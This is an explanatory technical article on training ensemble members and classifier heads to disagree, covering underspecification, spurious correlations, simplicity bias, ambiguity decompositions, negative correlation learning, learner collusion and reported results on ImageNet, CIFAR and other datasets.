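# Training classifier heads and ensemble members to disagree: methods, evidence and failure modes

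## Why train several hypotheses on the same labels?

A classifier maps inputs, such as photographs, to labels, such as "cow" and "camel". Ordinary training produces one classifier. An optimiser adjusts a neural network's weights until the average loss, a penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, is small on a set of labelled examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Other methods train several classifiers on the same labels and add a loss term that encourages them to differ from one another.

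People use these methods for one of two reasons. Some want more accurate predictions, and averaging several classifiers that make different mistakes cancels many of those mistakes. Others suspect that ordinary training will settle on the wrong classifier, so they train several in the hope that one is right. Researchers use the word "diversity" in both cases, so evidence for one aim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

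### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment about classifying pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so a network can reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a version in which every cow has grass behind it and every camel has sand. Two different functions then fit every label, one based on the animal and one based on the background. Each is a hypothesis, meaning a function from inputs to labels that fits the labelled data.

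Both hypotheses fit the labelled photographs (the source data) equally well. They differ only on the target data, the usually unlabelled inputs that the classifier will be used on. Given a cow in a desert, the animal classifier predicts "cow" and the background classifier predicts "camel". The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the source data but not in the target data.

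Real datasets have the same problem. Lee and colleagues mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain to treat it. A classifier that detects drains scores well on that collection but badly on untreated patients, the ones a doctor would want it for.

### Underspecification

The usual name for this situation, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same loss on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has a space of solutions and no grounds for choosing among them.

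Lee and colleagues write the same idea as a set. Let L(f) be the expected loss of a function f on the source distribution, and F the functions that the network can represent. The near-optimal set is

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

for some small ε. The animal classifier and the background classifier both belong to it. Any two members of the set give nearly identical predictions on source data, so more source data of the same kind, or a more careful validation split, will not separate them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, draw the practical conclusion that accuracy on the training distribution cannot pick out the model that will do best elsewhere, unless one brings in further assumptions.

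Training several hypotheses does not help when the intended function fits the source data substantially worse than another function does. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks. If so, a classifier that ignores them has a higher loss on the source data, and the intended function falls outside the near-optimal set, where a more thorough search of that set cannot find it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, because its classifiers will not be diverse if only one function can reach a low training loss.

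### Complete and incomplete correlation

Under a complete spurious correlation, no labelled example separates the spurious feature from the intended one. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this condition as the candidate concepts having a correlation of exactly 1 with each other on the source data and less than 1 on the target data. The mix rate is the share of target inputs on which the candidates imply different labels. Part of the paper's motivation is AI alignment, where two goals that coincide throughout training may diverge in new situations.

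If a few of the cows stand on sand, the correlation between cows and grass is incomplete, and the labels are in principle enough to tell which of the two they refer to. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes this argument with a dataset in which all the cow pictures contain a cow but only 80% contain grass, so grass cannot be what the label means. The argument requires clean labels, because a few pictures labelled "cow" with no cow in them would count against the animal as well. Most published remedies for spurious correlations depend on such exceptions and give them extra weight in training. The correlation is also incomplete in Waterbirds, a benchmark used throughout this literature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe it as having 95% of waterbirds in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. Lee and colleagues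 deleted the exceptions to make a version with a complete correlation.

Ordinary training may miss the answer even when the labels contain it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as a very easy signal and says that using it "barely hurts the loss". *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a toy problem in which the background coordinates are 100 times as large as the animal coordinates, and the animals appear on their usual background in 95%, 97% or 99% of examples, depending on the dataset. A rule that uses only the background is wrong on at most 5% of examples and is far easier to learn than one that uses the animal.

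### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature as simpler if a decision boundary with fewer straight pieces is enough to get the best accuracy obtainable from that feature alone. They built datasets in which they knew which feature was simpler. In the best-known dataset, each image stacks a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class pairs the digit zero with a car and the other pairs one with a truck, so either half of the image is enough to predict the label.

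Shah and colleagues found that four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles hardly changed the outputs. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy on them when the digits were absent.

The bias can also reduce accuracy on the training distribution. In another of their datasets, the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels, while 49 more complex features each predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy. Changing the optimiser or the regularisation did not help on these datasets. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network on the digit-and-vehicle images with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight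 to less prominent features, but that network did not learn the vehicles either.

Once a network confidently classifies an example using an easy feature, that example contributes almost no gradient, so little pushes the network to learn anything else from it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ (the XOR function), so neither is informative alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals the label on all but a share λ of the examples.

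Early in training, the network's outputs are close to zero and every example affects the weights about equally. The shortcut weights and the XOR weights both grow geometrically, but one term in the XOR weights' growth is smaller by a factor of √d, so they stay much smaller. By the time the shortcut weights are large, the network classifies the majority of examples by a wide margin. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, which removes most of the gradient that would have increased the XOR weights. According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

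The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so it covers only correlations that are close to complete. LaBonte and Muthukumar have more hopeful results for a fixed, larger share of exceptions, but these come from simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron, not a full theorem. In the simulations, the shortcut weights first grew and then shrank, and some neurons went on to learn XOR while others kept the shortcut. Lim and colleagues' results on incomplete correlations are less encouraging. They show that in linear networks, features shared by larger groups of examples are learned faster and keep more influence on the output after training has converged. They found similar patterns in experiments with a larger image network.

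### Different random starts are often not enough

The easiest way to get several hypotheses is to train the same network repeatedly from different random initial weights. Averaging their predictions gives a deep ensemble. A natural hope is that one member will be an animal classifier.

Shah and colleagues trained networks on data where one feature was simple but noisy and the others were complex but predicted the labels perfectly. Every network relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at the 75% accuracy of a single network. In a second test with many equally simple features, the random initialization determined which features each network used, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%.

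Lee and colleagues found a similar failure on images. On their complete version of Waterbirds, an ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst) of 34.8%. Using some target labels to choose the better member raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because neither member classified birds well. Their method, DivDis, trains two classifiers to disagree on unlabelled target images, then selects one in the same way, and it reached 82.4%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the ordinary ensemble did not train on those unlabelled images, but it does show that selection helps little when the right hypothesis is not among the candidates.

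Networks trained from different random starts can have similar test accuracy but behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, that differed only in the random seed. On the usual ImageNet test set, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Copies of the language model BERT with nearly equal test scores also differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation.

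These findings are consistent with each other if the variety in an ensemble depends on how much easier some features are to learn than others. When several features are about equally easy, chance determines which ones each member of a deep ensemble uses, so the members differ. But if one feature is much easier than the rest, as grass is easier to learn than the shape of a cow, every member learns that feature regardless of its random start. An explicit reward for difference can help most in this second case.

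### Heads on one network, or separate networks

Rewarding difference requires several classifiers, which can be built in two ways. One is to attach several small classifiers, called heads, to a single network body, called the backbone. Each head computes its own answer from the backbone's features. The other is to train several complete networks with no shared parts. A "member" is either a head or a whole network.

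Adding heads takes little compute. DivDis needs one network and one training run however many heads it has. According to Lee and colleagues, each training step takes about twice the compute of an ordinary one, mostly because it processes a batch of target images as well as a batch of source images. With separate networks, the compute for training and prediction and the storage space are multiplied by the number of members. Comparing the networks during training requires further resources. Yunis wanted to compare each new network with all earlier ones, but this took too much memory or disk space, so Yunis used one randomly chosen earlier network at each step.

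The drawback of sharing a backbone is that the heads can only use the features it passes on. If the backbone is frozen, all the heads receive the same features, labels and objective, and *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) warns that they may drift towards similar functions even from different random initializations. Worse, the backbone may have discarded the intended feature. Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, reports that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with the shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and the deep layers mostly forgetting the intended one. Heads take their input from those deep layers. DivDis trains the backbone along with the heads, which at least gives the backbone a chance to keep both features.

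Separate networks avoid the bottleneck, and one can train them in sequence so that each has to learn new features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained successive models on features that earlier ones had not used, and the resulting ensembles were significantly more robust to random input noise.

### What counts as different

Comparing the members' weights is an unreliable way to tell whether they use different features. Yunis barred each new network from the main weight directions of its predecessors. With a small network on the digit-and-vehicle images, later networks did come to use the vehicles. With larger image networks, the members were about as similar to each other as ordinary reruns, probably because a network can store the same features in a different order. Methods therefore measure difference in one of three other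 places.

The most direct way to make hypotheses differ is to train them to make different predictions. All hypotheses must give the same answers on the source data, so a loss that rewards different predictions usually needs unlabelled inputs on which they can disagree. Different predictions do not guarantee different features. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every target image while relying on the same feature, so they train for statistically independent predictions instead of opposite ones.

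Input gradients measure how sensitive a classifier's output is to small changes in each part of the input. On a photograph of a cow on grass, the animal classifier and the background classifier both predict "cow", but the first is sensitive to the cow pixels and the second to the grass pixels. A loss on input gradients can therefore separate the two classifiers on labelled images where their predictions agree.

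One can also compare models' internal features, the values their layers compute on the way to an answer. Here too, a measured difference may mean little. Yunis trained language models with a penalty on the similarity of these features. The measured similarity fell, but the gradients of the prediction task stayed as similar as before, which Yunis takes as a sign that the models' predictions had barely changed.

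The suitable measure depends on the aim. Suppose training has produced a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier that are equally confident. This pair is ideal for discovering the intended hypothesis, because the true label of a single photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. But the pair is almost useless for improving an average, because the two predictions on that photograph cancel out and the average favours neither label. Averaging requires members that are mostly right and make their errors on different inputs, whereas discovery requires only one good hypothesis and some way to identify it.

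## How does disagreement lower the error of an average?

When members predict a number and the loss is squared error, the error of their averaged prediction is lower than their average error by exactly the variance of their predictions around the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this result in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and much of the later theory of ensembles builds on it.

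### Squared error

Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1. Both members are 3 away from the mean prediction, so their average squared distance from it is 9. Subtracting this from the average squared error gives the squared error of the mean prediction, 10 − 9 = 1.

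The same subtraction works for any set of predictions. Let y be the true value, fᵢ the prediction of member i, and f̄ the mean of all the predictions. A member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's own error:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y)

Now average over the members. The last term vanishes, because distances above and below a mean cancel, and rearranging the rest gives

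(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

Krogh and Vedelsby call the subtracted term the ambiguity. It is the squared-error case of the diversity gap, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. The ambiguity is zero if all members agree and positive otherwise, so the mean prediction's squared error never exceeds the members' average squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the same identity to AI systems that forecast yes-or-no questions, with y equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no.

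The mean can still be worse than the best member. If two members predict 10 and 14 and one of them is exactly right, the mean of 12 has a squared error of 4.

The ambiguity does not depend on y, so one can measure it on unlabelled data. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to decide which inputs were worth labelling. They trained five networks to reproduce a square wave, adding one training example at a time. Picking the input on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 candidates, led to significantly lower error than picking at random. Large disagreement reliably indicates error, because the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity, but members can also agree on a wrong answer.

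### Cross-entropy

Classifiers output probabilities, and their usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With this loss, the benefit of averaging depends on whether the ensemble averages its members' probabilities or their scores (also called logits), the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities in its final step. Most deep ensembles average probabilities, according to *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023).

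Suppose two members classify a photograph as either "cow" or "camel", and they give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. If the animal is a cow, their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, an average of 0.3993. The averaged probability is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.3567, so the diversity gap is 0.0426. In general, if pᵢ is member i's probability for the true class and p̄ is the mean of these probabilities, then

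diversity gap = average of ln(p̄ / pᵢ)

The gap is never negative, but it depends on the label. If the animal is a camel, the same two members assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 to the true class, and the gap is about seven times as large.

Averaging scores removes this dependence. With two classes, the score can be the logarithm of the odds, which is ln 9 for the first member and 0 for the other. The mean is ln 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75 for "cow". The diversity gap is now the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the ensemble's distribution to each member's, and this average is the same whichever animal is in the photograph.

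| True class | Average member loss | Loss, probabilities averaged | Gap | Loss, scores averaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.3993 | 0.3567 | 0.0426 | 0.2877 | 0.1116 |
| Camel | 1.4979 | 1.2040 | 0.2939 | 1.3863 | 0.1116 |

In this example, averaging scores is better if the confident member is right and worse if it is wrong. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, likewise note that neither method is always more accurate.

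*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that covers both squared error and cross-entropy. For any sufficiently smooth loss, the diversity gap is half the average squared distance of the members from their mean, with each squared distance weighted by the curvature of the loss. Squared error has constant curvature, but cross-entropy curves more sharply at low probabilities, which is why averaging probabilities helped more when the animal was a camel.

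Disagreement does not guarantee better accuracy. When three classifiers vote on a photograph, the vote removes a mistake if only one is wrong, but discards the correct answer if only one is right. Wood and colleagues call these cases "good" and "bad" diversity, and prove that the effect of disagreement on accuracy depends on the true labels, however the members are combined.

### Why more disagreement can make the average worse

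Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", provided that the members' own errors do not rise. This is hard to achieve because changing a member's prediction usually changes both its error and the ambiguity. The true value in this table is again 10.

| Predictions | Mean | Average member error | Ambiguity | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
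| 8 and 16 | 12 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 and 14 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14, moving either prediction outwards by 2 raises the ambiguity from 9 to 16. Moving the 14 to 16 worsens the mean from 11 to 12, while moving the 8 to 6 brings it to exactly 10. The mean is also exactly 10 when both members predict 10, with no ambiguity. *LoMETab* (2026), on ensembles for tabular data, states that the ensemble's error falls only if ambiguity rises by more than the average member error does.

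Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, show why ambiguity and member error tend to rise and fall together. When both are averaged over the training sets that the members might have received, they contain the same quantity, which combines how much each member's predictions vary between training sets with how far apart the members' typical predictions are. Increasing this quantity raises both terms equally, so it cancels when ambiguity is subtracted from member error and the ensemble's error stays the same.

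Krogh and Vedelsby tested whether making networks differ more would lower an ensemble's error, even if each network had less data. They had 200 examples and withheld a different subset from each of five networks. Withholding 40 examples from each network left the ensemble's error the same as withholding none. In other set-ups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and they concluded that it was unclear when to expect an improvement.

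### Negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning, presented in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (Liu and Yao, 1999), makes the balance between member error and ambiguity adjustable. It trains all the members together and adds a correlation penalty to each member's squared error. The penalty is the member's deviation from the ensemble mean multiplied by the sum of the other members' deviations. Since all the deviations add up to zero, the penalty equals −(fᵢ − f̄)², which falls as the member moves away from the mean.

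Brown and colleagues showed that this amounts to training on Krogh and Vedelsby's identity with a weight λ on the ambiguity:

loss = ½ × [average of (fᵢ − y)² − λ × average of (fᵢ − f̄)²]

The gradient with respect to member i's prediction is proportional to

(1 − λ)(fᵢ − y) + λ(f̄ − y)

At λ = 0, only the member's own error matters, so the members train independently. At λ = 1, only the error of the mean matters, so the ensemble trains as one large network.

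In the example with predictions of 8 and 14 and a true value of 10, training at λ = 0 raises the 8 and lowers the 14. At λ = 1 it lowers both, because their mean of 11 is too high. Once λ exceeds two thirds, training moves the member at 8 further from the truth to reduce the error of the average.

The method fails when λ is greater than 1. Suppose two members predict 10 − a and 10 + a for a target of 10. Their average squared error and their ambiguity are both a², so the loss is ½(1 − λ)a². If λ is greater than 1, training can reduce the loss without limit by increasing a. Brown and colleagues derived an upper bound on λ of M/(M − 1) for M members, which is slightly above 1 in large ensembles, but warned that training might fail before λ reaches it. Jeffares and colleagues later proved that, for a wide range of losses, any weight above 1 gives the loss no lower limit. When λ is exactly 1,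 the loss in this example is zero for any a, so the problem that Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion can still occur. Yunis, who adapted negative correlation learning to language models, trained the members one after another because training them jointly can easily produce poor solutions.

Brown and colleagues tested negative correlation learning on 6,912 chemical compounds, predicting a property related to how a substance is absorbed. An ensemble of twelve small networks had a mean squared error of 0.587 with this method and 0.769 with independent training. By their conversion formula, the best setting corresponds to a λ of about 0.92, which is close to training the ensemble as a single network. On a dataset of Boston house prices, however, the method did significantly worse than bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, and boosting, which trains members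 in sequence to correct earlier errors.

The gains were largest for ensembles of many simple networks and shrank as the individual networks grew. On the chemical data, 16 networks with two hidden units each did as well as a similar-sized ensemble with six units each. A likely reason is that a λ near 1 lets small networks act as one larger network, which can fit more complicated functions. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, call diversity "inverse regularisation" because rewarding it increases the ensemble's capacity, which regularisation restrains. The extra capacity can also do harm. The method tends to fit noise, which *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* attributes to training a single machine with no regularisation at λ = 1.

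*Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) divides the squared error differently and puts the adjustable weight on the product of a member's error and the other members' combined error. Zou reports better results than negative correlation learning and other baselines on every dataset tested.

### Bias, variance and diversity

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity describes one ensemble after training. Wood and colleagues describe the error to expect from a training procedure, averaged over the training sets and random starts that it might receive. Imagine repeating the training many times. With squared error, a member's bias is the squared distance between its average prediction over all the repeats and the best possible prediction. Its variance measures how much the predictions from individual runs scatter around that average. Wood and colleagues prove that

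expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the randomness in the labels that no model can predict, and diversity is the expected ambiguity. The equation also holds for cross-entropy and several other losses if the type of average matches the loss. The matching average is the ordinary mean for squared error and the average of the scores for cross-entropy. Averaging probabilities instead makes the last term depend on the labels.

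When all the members come from the same training procedure, diversity cannot exceed their average variance, so averaging can cancel variance but not bias. If the procedure always produces a classifier that relies on the background, its mistake on a cow in the desert is part of the bias, and adding members does not correct it. Consistent with this, Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of networks that all relied on the same noisy feature were no more accurate than one network. Combining different kinds of model can reduce bias because their typical predictions differ.

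Diversity has a minus sign in the equation, but increasing it is certain to lower the error only if bias and variance stay the same. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that in practice, attempts to increase diversity often change bias and variance too.

Adding members trained in the same way leaves bias and variance unchanged. When Wood and colleagues added more bagged decision trees to an ensemble that classified handwritten digits, diversity explained almost all of the improvement in accuracy over the average tree (r² ≈ 0.996). When they fixed the number of trees at ten and varied their depth, bias and variance changed too, and r² fell to about 0.59. In their ensembles of neural networks on the digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble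 had the lower loss.

### Why trees and small networks gained

The older bias–variance–covariance decomposition, which Brown and colleagues also use, helps explain why a method can make every member worse and still improve the average. Suppose each of M members has variance V, and C is the average covariance between two members, a measure of how far their predictions vary together. The variance of their mean is then

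V/M + (1 − 1/M) × C

In a large ensemble, the first term is close to zero, so raising each member's variance V adds little to the variance of the average. Lowering the covariance C between members reduces the variance of the average by almost as much as C falls. For example, suppose one ensemble has V = 4 and C = 2, and another has V = 5 and C = 1. With a single member, the variances are 4 and 5, so the second is worse. With two members, both ensembles have a variance of 3. With thirty, the variances are about 2.07 and 1.13, so the second ensemble is clearly better even though its individual members are worse.

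Decision trees suit this trade-off because a deep tree has low bias but high variance. A tree predicts by applying a series of tests to the input. Bagging makes the trees differ by resampling the data, and a random forest also restricts each test to a random subset of the features. Wood and colleagues compared these methods on California house prices, using 30 trees in each ensemble. A single tree of limited depth had a mean squared error of 0.47, and bagging such trees reduced it to 0.35. With unlimited depth, bagging gave 0.30 and a random forest gave 0.28. Diversity cancelled nearly all of the variance in the unlimited-depth trees, so the error was close to their average bias of about 0.28. On the handwritten digits, the random forest was worse than bagging with few trees but better with more.

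Sollich and Krogh, in *Learning with ensembles*, found that large ensembles of linear models do better when the members overfit their training data. Overfitting hurts a single model by adding variance, but averaging over many members removes much of that variance.

Small neural networks also gained from training for diversity, though probably for a different reason. A network with a few hidden units is too simple for many tasks, and negative correlation learning lets several of them together fit a function that none could fit alone. Large modern networks have much less to gain in either way. As Abe and colleagues note, these networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, and there is evidence that making networks very large reduces their variance. Many of their predictions are also confident and correct, and on those inputs an ensemble member can disagree with the others only by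 giving the right answer a lower probability.

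## Does rewarding disagreement on labelled data make an ensemble more accurate?

Rewarding disagreement on labelled data often makes ensembles of small networks more accurate, but with the large networks that most people now use for classification, it usually lowers accuracy or leaves it about the same. On ImageNet, the reward at full strength lowered ensemble accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points compared with training the members separately.

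### The weighted loss

To reward disagreement during training, one can subtract a multiple of the diversity gap from the members' loss:

loss = average member loss − β × diversity gap

Since the gap is the average member loss minus the ensemble loss, this equals

loss = (1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss

This extends negative correlation learning to other losses, with β in place of λ. As before, the members train independently at β = 0 and jointly at β = 1.

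Joint training minimises the ensemble's loss, which is what matters at test time, but it does little to improve a poor member when the other members are doing well. Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of two members, and they give the true class 0.99 and 0.1. By the gradient formulas that Jeffares and colleagues derive, independent training pushes up the second member's score for the true class with a gradient of 0.45. Joint training does so with a gradient of only 0.08, because the first member already raises the average probability to 0.545. If both members were at 0.1, the two gradients would be the same size.

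The loss again has no lower bound when β is above 1, because training can lower it by making members worse. Suppose β = 1.5 and a classifier's first member gives the true class a probability of 0.99. If the second member also gives it 0.99, the weighted loss is 0.010. If the second gives it 0.01, the averaged probability is still 0.5, and the weighted loss falls to −0.11. At 0.0001, the weighted loss falls to −1.25. The second member's own loss can grow without limit, while the averaged probability never drops below 0.495. Jeffares and colleagues use the same construction in their proof for classifiers.

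### Joint training on ImageNet

Jeffares and colleagues compared β = 0 and β = 1 on ImageNet with eight kinds of network. They trained every network from scratch, adjusted settings such as the learning rate for each, and averaged the members' probabilities.

| Network | Members | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
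| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.00% | 53.41% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 5 | 68.56% | 61.96% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29% | 54.69% |

Independent training produced the most accurate ensemble in every comparison, and earlier work had mostly found the same. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2020) reported excellent results from two forms of joint training, but both turned out to be equivalent to independent training.

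*Why M Heads Are Better than One* (2015) suggested that training the members jointly on the ensemble's loss gives a worse result because they all receive identical gradients, so nothing makes them diverge. Jeffares and colleagues point out that the gradients are identical only when the ensemble averages scores. When it averages probabilities, the members receive different gradients, and joint training still does badly.

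### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues' explanation is that joint training can produce members that differ without making the ensemble more accurate. Each member's prediction of a number can be written as a shared guess plus its own offset. Under independent training, the best offset for every member is zero if the shared guess is right. Under joint training, only the average of the offsets matters, so offsets of +100 and −100 are as good as 0 and 0. They call this learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average. The diversity gap is then very large, even though the ensemble is equivalent to a single predictor.

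They looked for three expected signs of collusion in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks trained on four regression datasets with β between 0 and 1.

The first is a diversity gap that is disproportionately large relative to the ensemble's error. On test data, the gap stayed fairly low for most values of β but rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error, meaning that the members were further from one another than their average was from the truth.

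In regression, training with weight β is equivalent to training each member alone on a target shifted to make up for the ensemble's current error. This shift grows without limit as β approaches 1, which explains why the rise is so steep. For example, if the true value is 10 and the ensemble predicts 11, the equivalent target for each member is 9 at β = 0.75 and 1 at β = 0.99.

The second test removed the crudest form of collusion, in which a member always predicts too high or always too low. Jeffares and colleagues shifted each member's predictions by a constant so that their average matched the ensemble's. This leaves every ensemble prediction unchanged, yet at β = 1 it typically removed about half of the diversity. A constant offset carries no information about the input, so the diversity it removed was certainly fake. The rest might be genuine or might come from collusion that varies from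 input to input.

For the third test, they deleted 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random and averaged the rest. If two members' errors cancel, deleting one exposes the other's error. Deletions did little harm at most values of β but greatly increased the error near β = 1. This result is weaker evidence than the second test's, because an ensemble whose members had usefully specialised would also do badly with some of them missing.

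Collusion does not always hurt accuracy. On one of the four datasets, about Facebook posts, the diversity gap grew sharply but test error barely changed. Nearly all the useful information in that dataset seems to lie in a single feature, so genuine diversity could do little to help.

Joint training was more clearly harmful on image classification. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, it lowered the training loss more slowly and ended with a higher test loss. It first raised the diversity gap and only later reduced the members' own errors. This fits the theory, since making members disagree is easier than teaching them to classify.

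Ensembles of ResNets on the CIFAR datasets were least accurate at β = 1, but collusion usually appeared only as β approached 1. Ensembles of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had their lowest test loss at an intermediate β. Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by randomly leaving members out of each training step, so that no member could rely on another to cancel its errors. Diversity fell, as intended, but each member saw less data and became weaker, which eliminated the benefit.

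### Small networks gain and large networks lose

Since joint training is the extreme case, a more moderate reward might still help. Abe and colleagues tested this with 574 ensembles, using four image datasets and six network architectures. They classed LeNet and ResNet 8 as small and networks such as ResNet 18 as large. Most of the ensembles had four members.

They used four rewards. The first is the diversity gap itself, as in the β loss. The second is the variance of the probabilities that members give to the true class. The third and fourth use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart probability distributions are, so they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong classes. The third compares each member with the average of the others, and the fourth compares all the members at once.

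Rewarding disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 cases with small networks. With large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 cases and made no significant difference in most of the rest.

| Reward | Small networks: helped | Small: harmed | Large networks: helped | Large: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity gap | 17 of 23 | 0 | 3 of 34 | 23 |
| Variance on the true class | 20 of 20 | 0 | 5 of 35 | 25 |
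| Each member against the rest | 10 of 23 | 11 | 1 of 31 | 18 |
| All members at once | 16 of 20 | 1 | 7 of 34 | 17 |

The percentages depend on which reward strengths were tested, so they are not odds. The same network and dataset appear several times, at different strengths. The contrast between small and large networks is much better supported because it holds for all four rewards, although the reward that compares each member with the rest hurt small networks about as often as it helped them.

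Abe and colleagues also penalised disagreement instead of rewarding it. Small networks did worse in 56% of cases, while large networks did as well as before or better in 74%.

The experiments on the full ImageNet dataset were limited to a few runs, with three ResNet-18 networks in each ensemble. Independent training reached 71.49% accuracy. Rewarding disagreement gave 71.10% at β = 0.5 and 70.16% at β = 0.9, while a small penalty on disagreement (β = −0.1) gave 71.37%. These figures have no error estimates, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but they fit well with the other ImageNet results, where accuracy fell by about one point at β = 0.9 and by more than five points for ResNet-18 at β = 1.

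Rewarding disagreement shifts gradually from helping to hurting as the networks get larger. On a tabular dataset about forest cover, increasing the reward steadily improved ensembles of the smallest networks tested (two layers of 32 units) and steadily worsened ensembles of the largest (eight layers of 1,024 units). For networks with eight layers of 512 units, a moderate reward helped and a stronger one hurt.

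Extra disagreement again made large networks less accurate when they were tested on unfamiliar data. The data came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

### Confident, correct predictions

Abe and colleagues argue that network size matters because large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, and disagreement on those inputs can only do harm.

Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's loss is 0.010 and the diversity gap is zero. If one member drops to 0.79 so that the two disagree, the averaged probability is 0.89 and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.117. The average member loss grows by 0.113, far more than the 0.006 increase in the diversity gap.

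Suppose both members give the true class a probability of 0.5. If one rises to 0.7 and the other falls to 0.3, the average is still 0.5, so the ensemble's loss does not change. Small networks make more of these uncertain predictions, and more mistakes, so their ensembles can gain more from members that differ.

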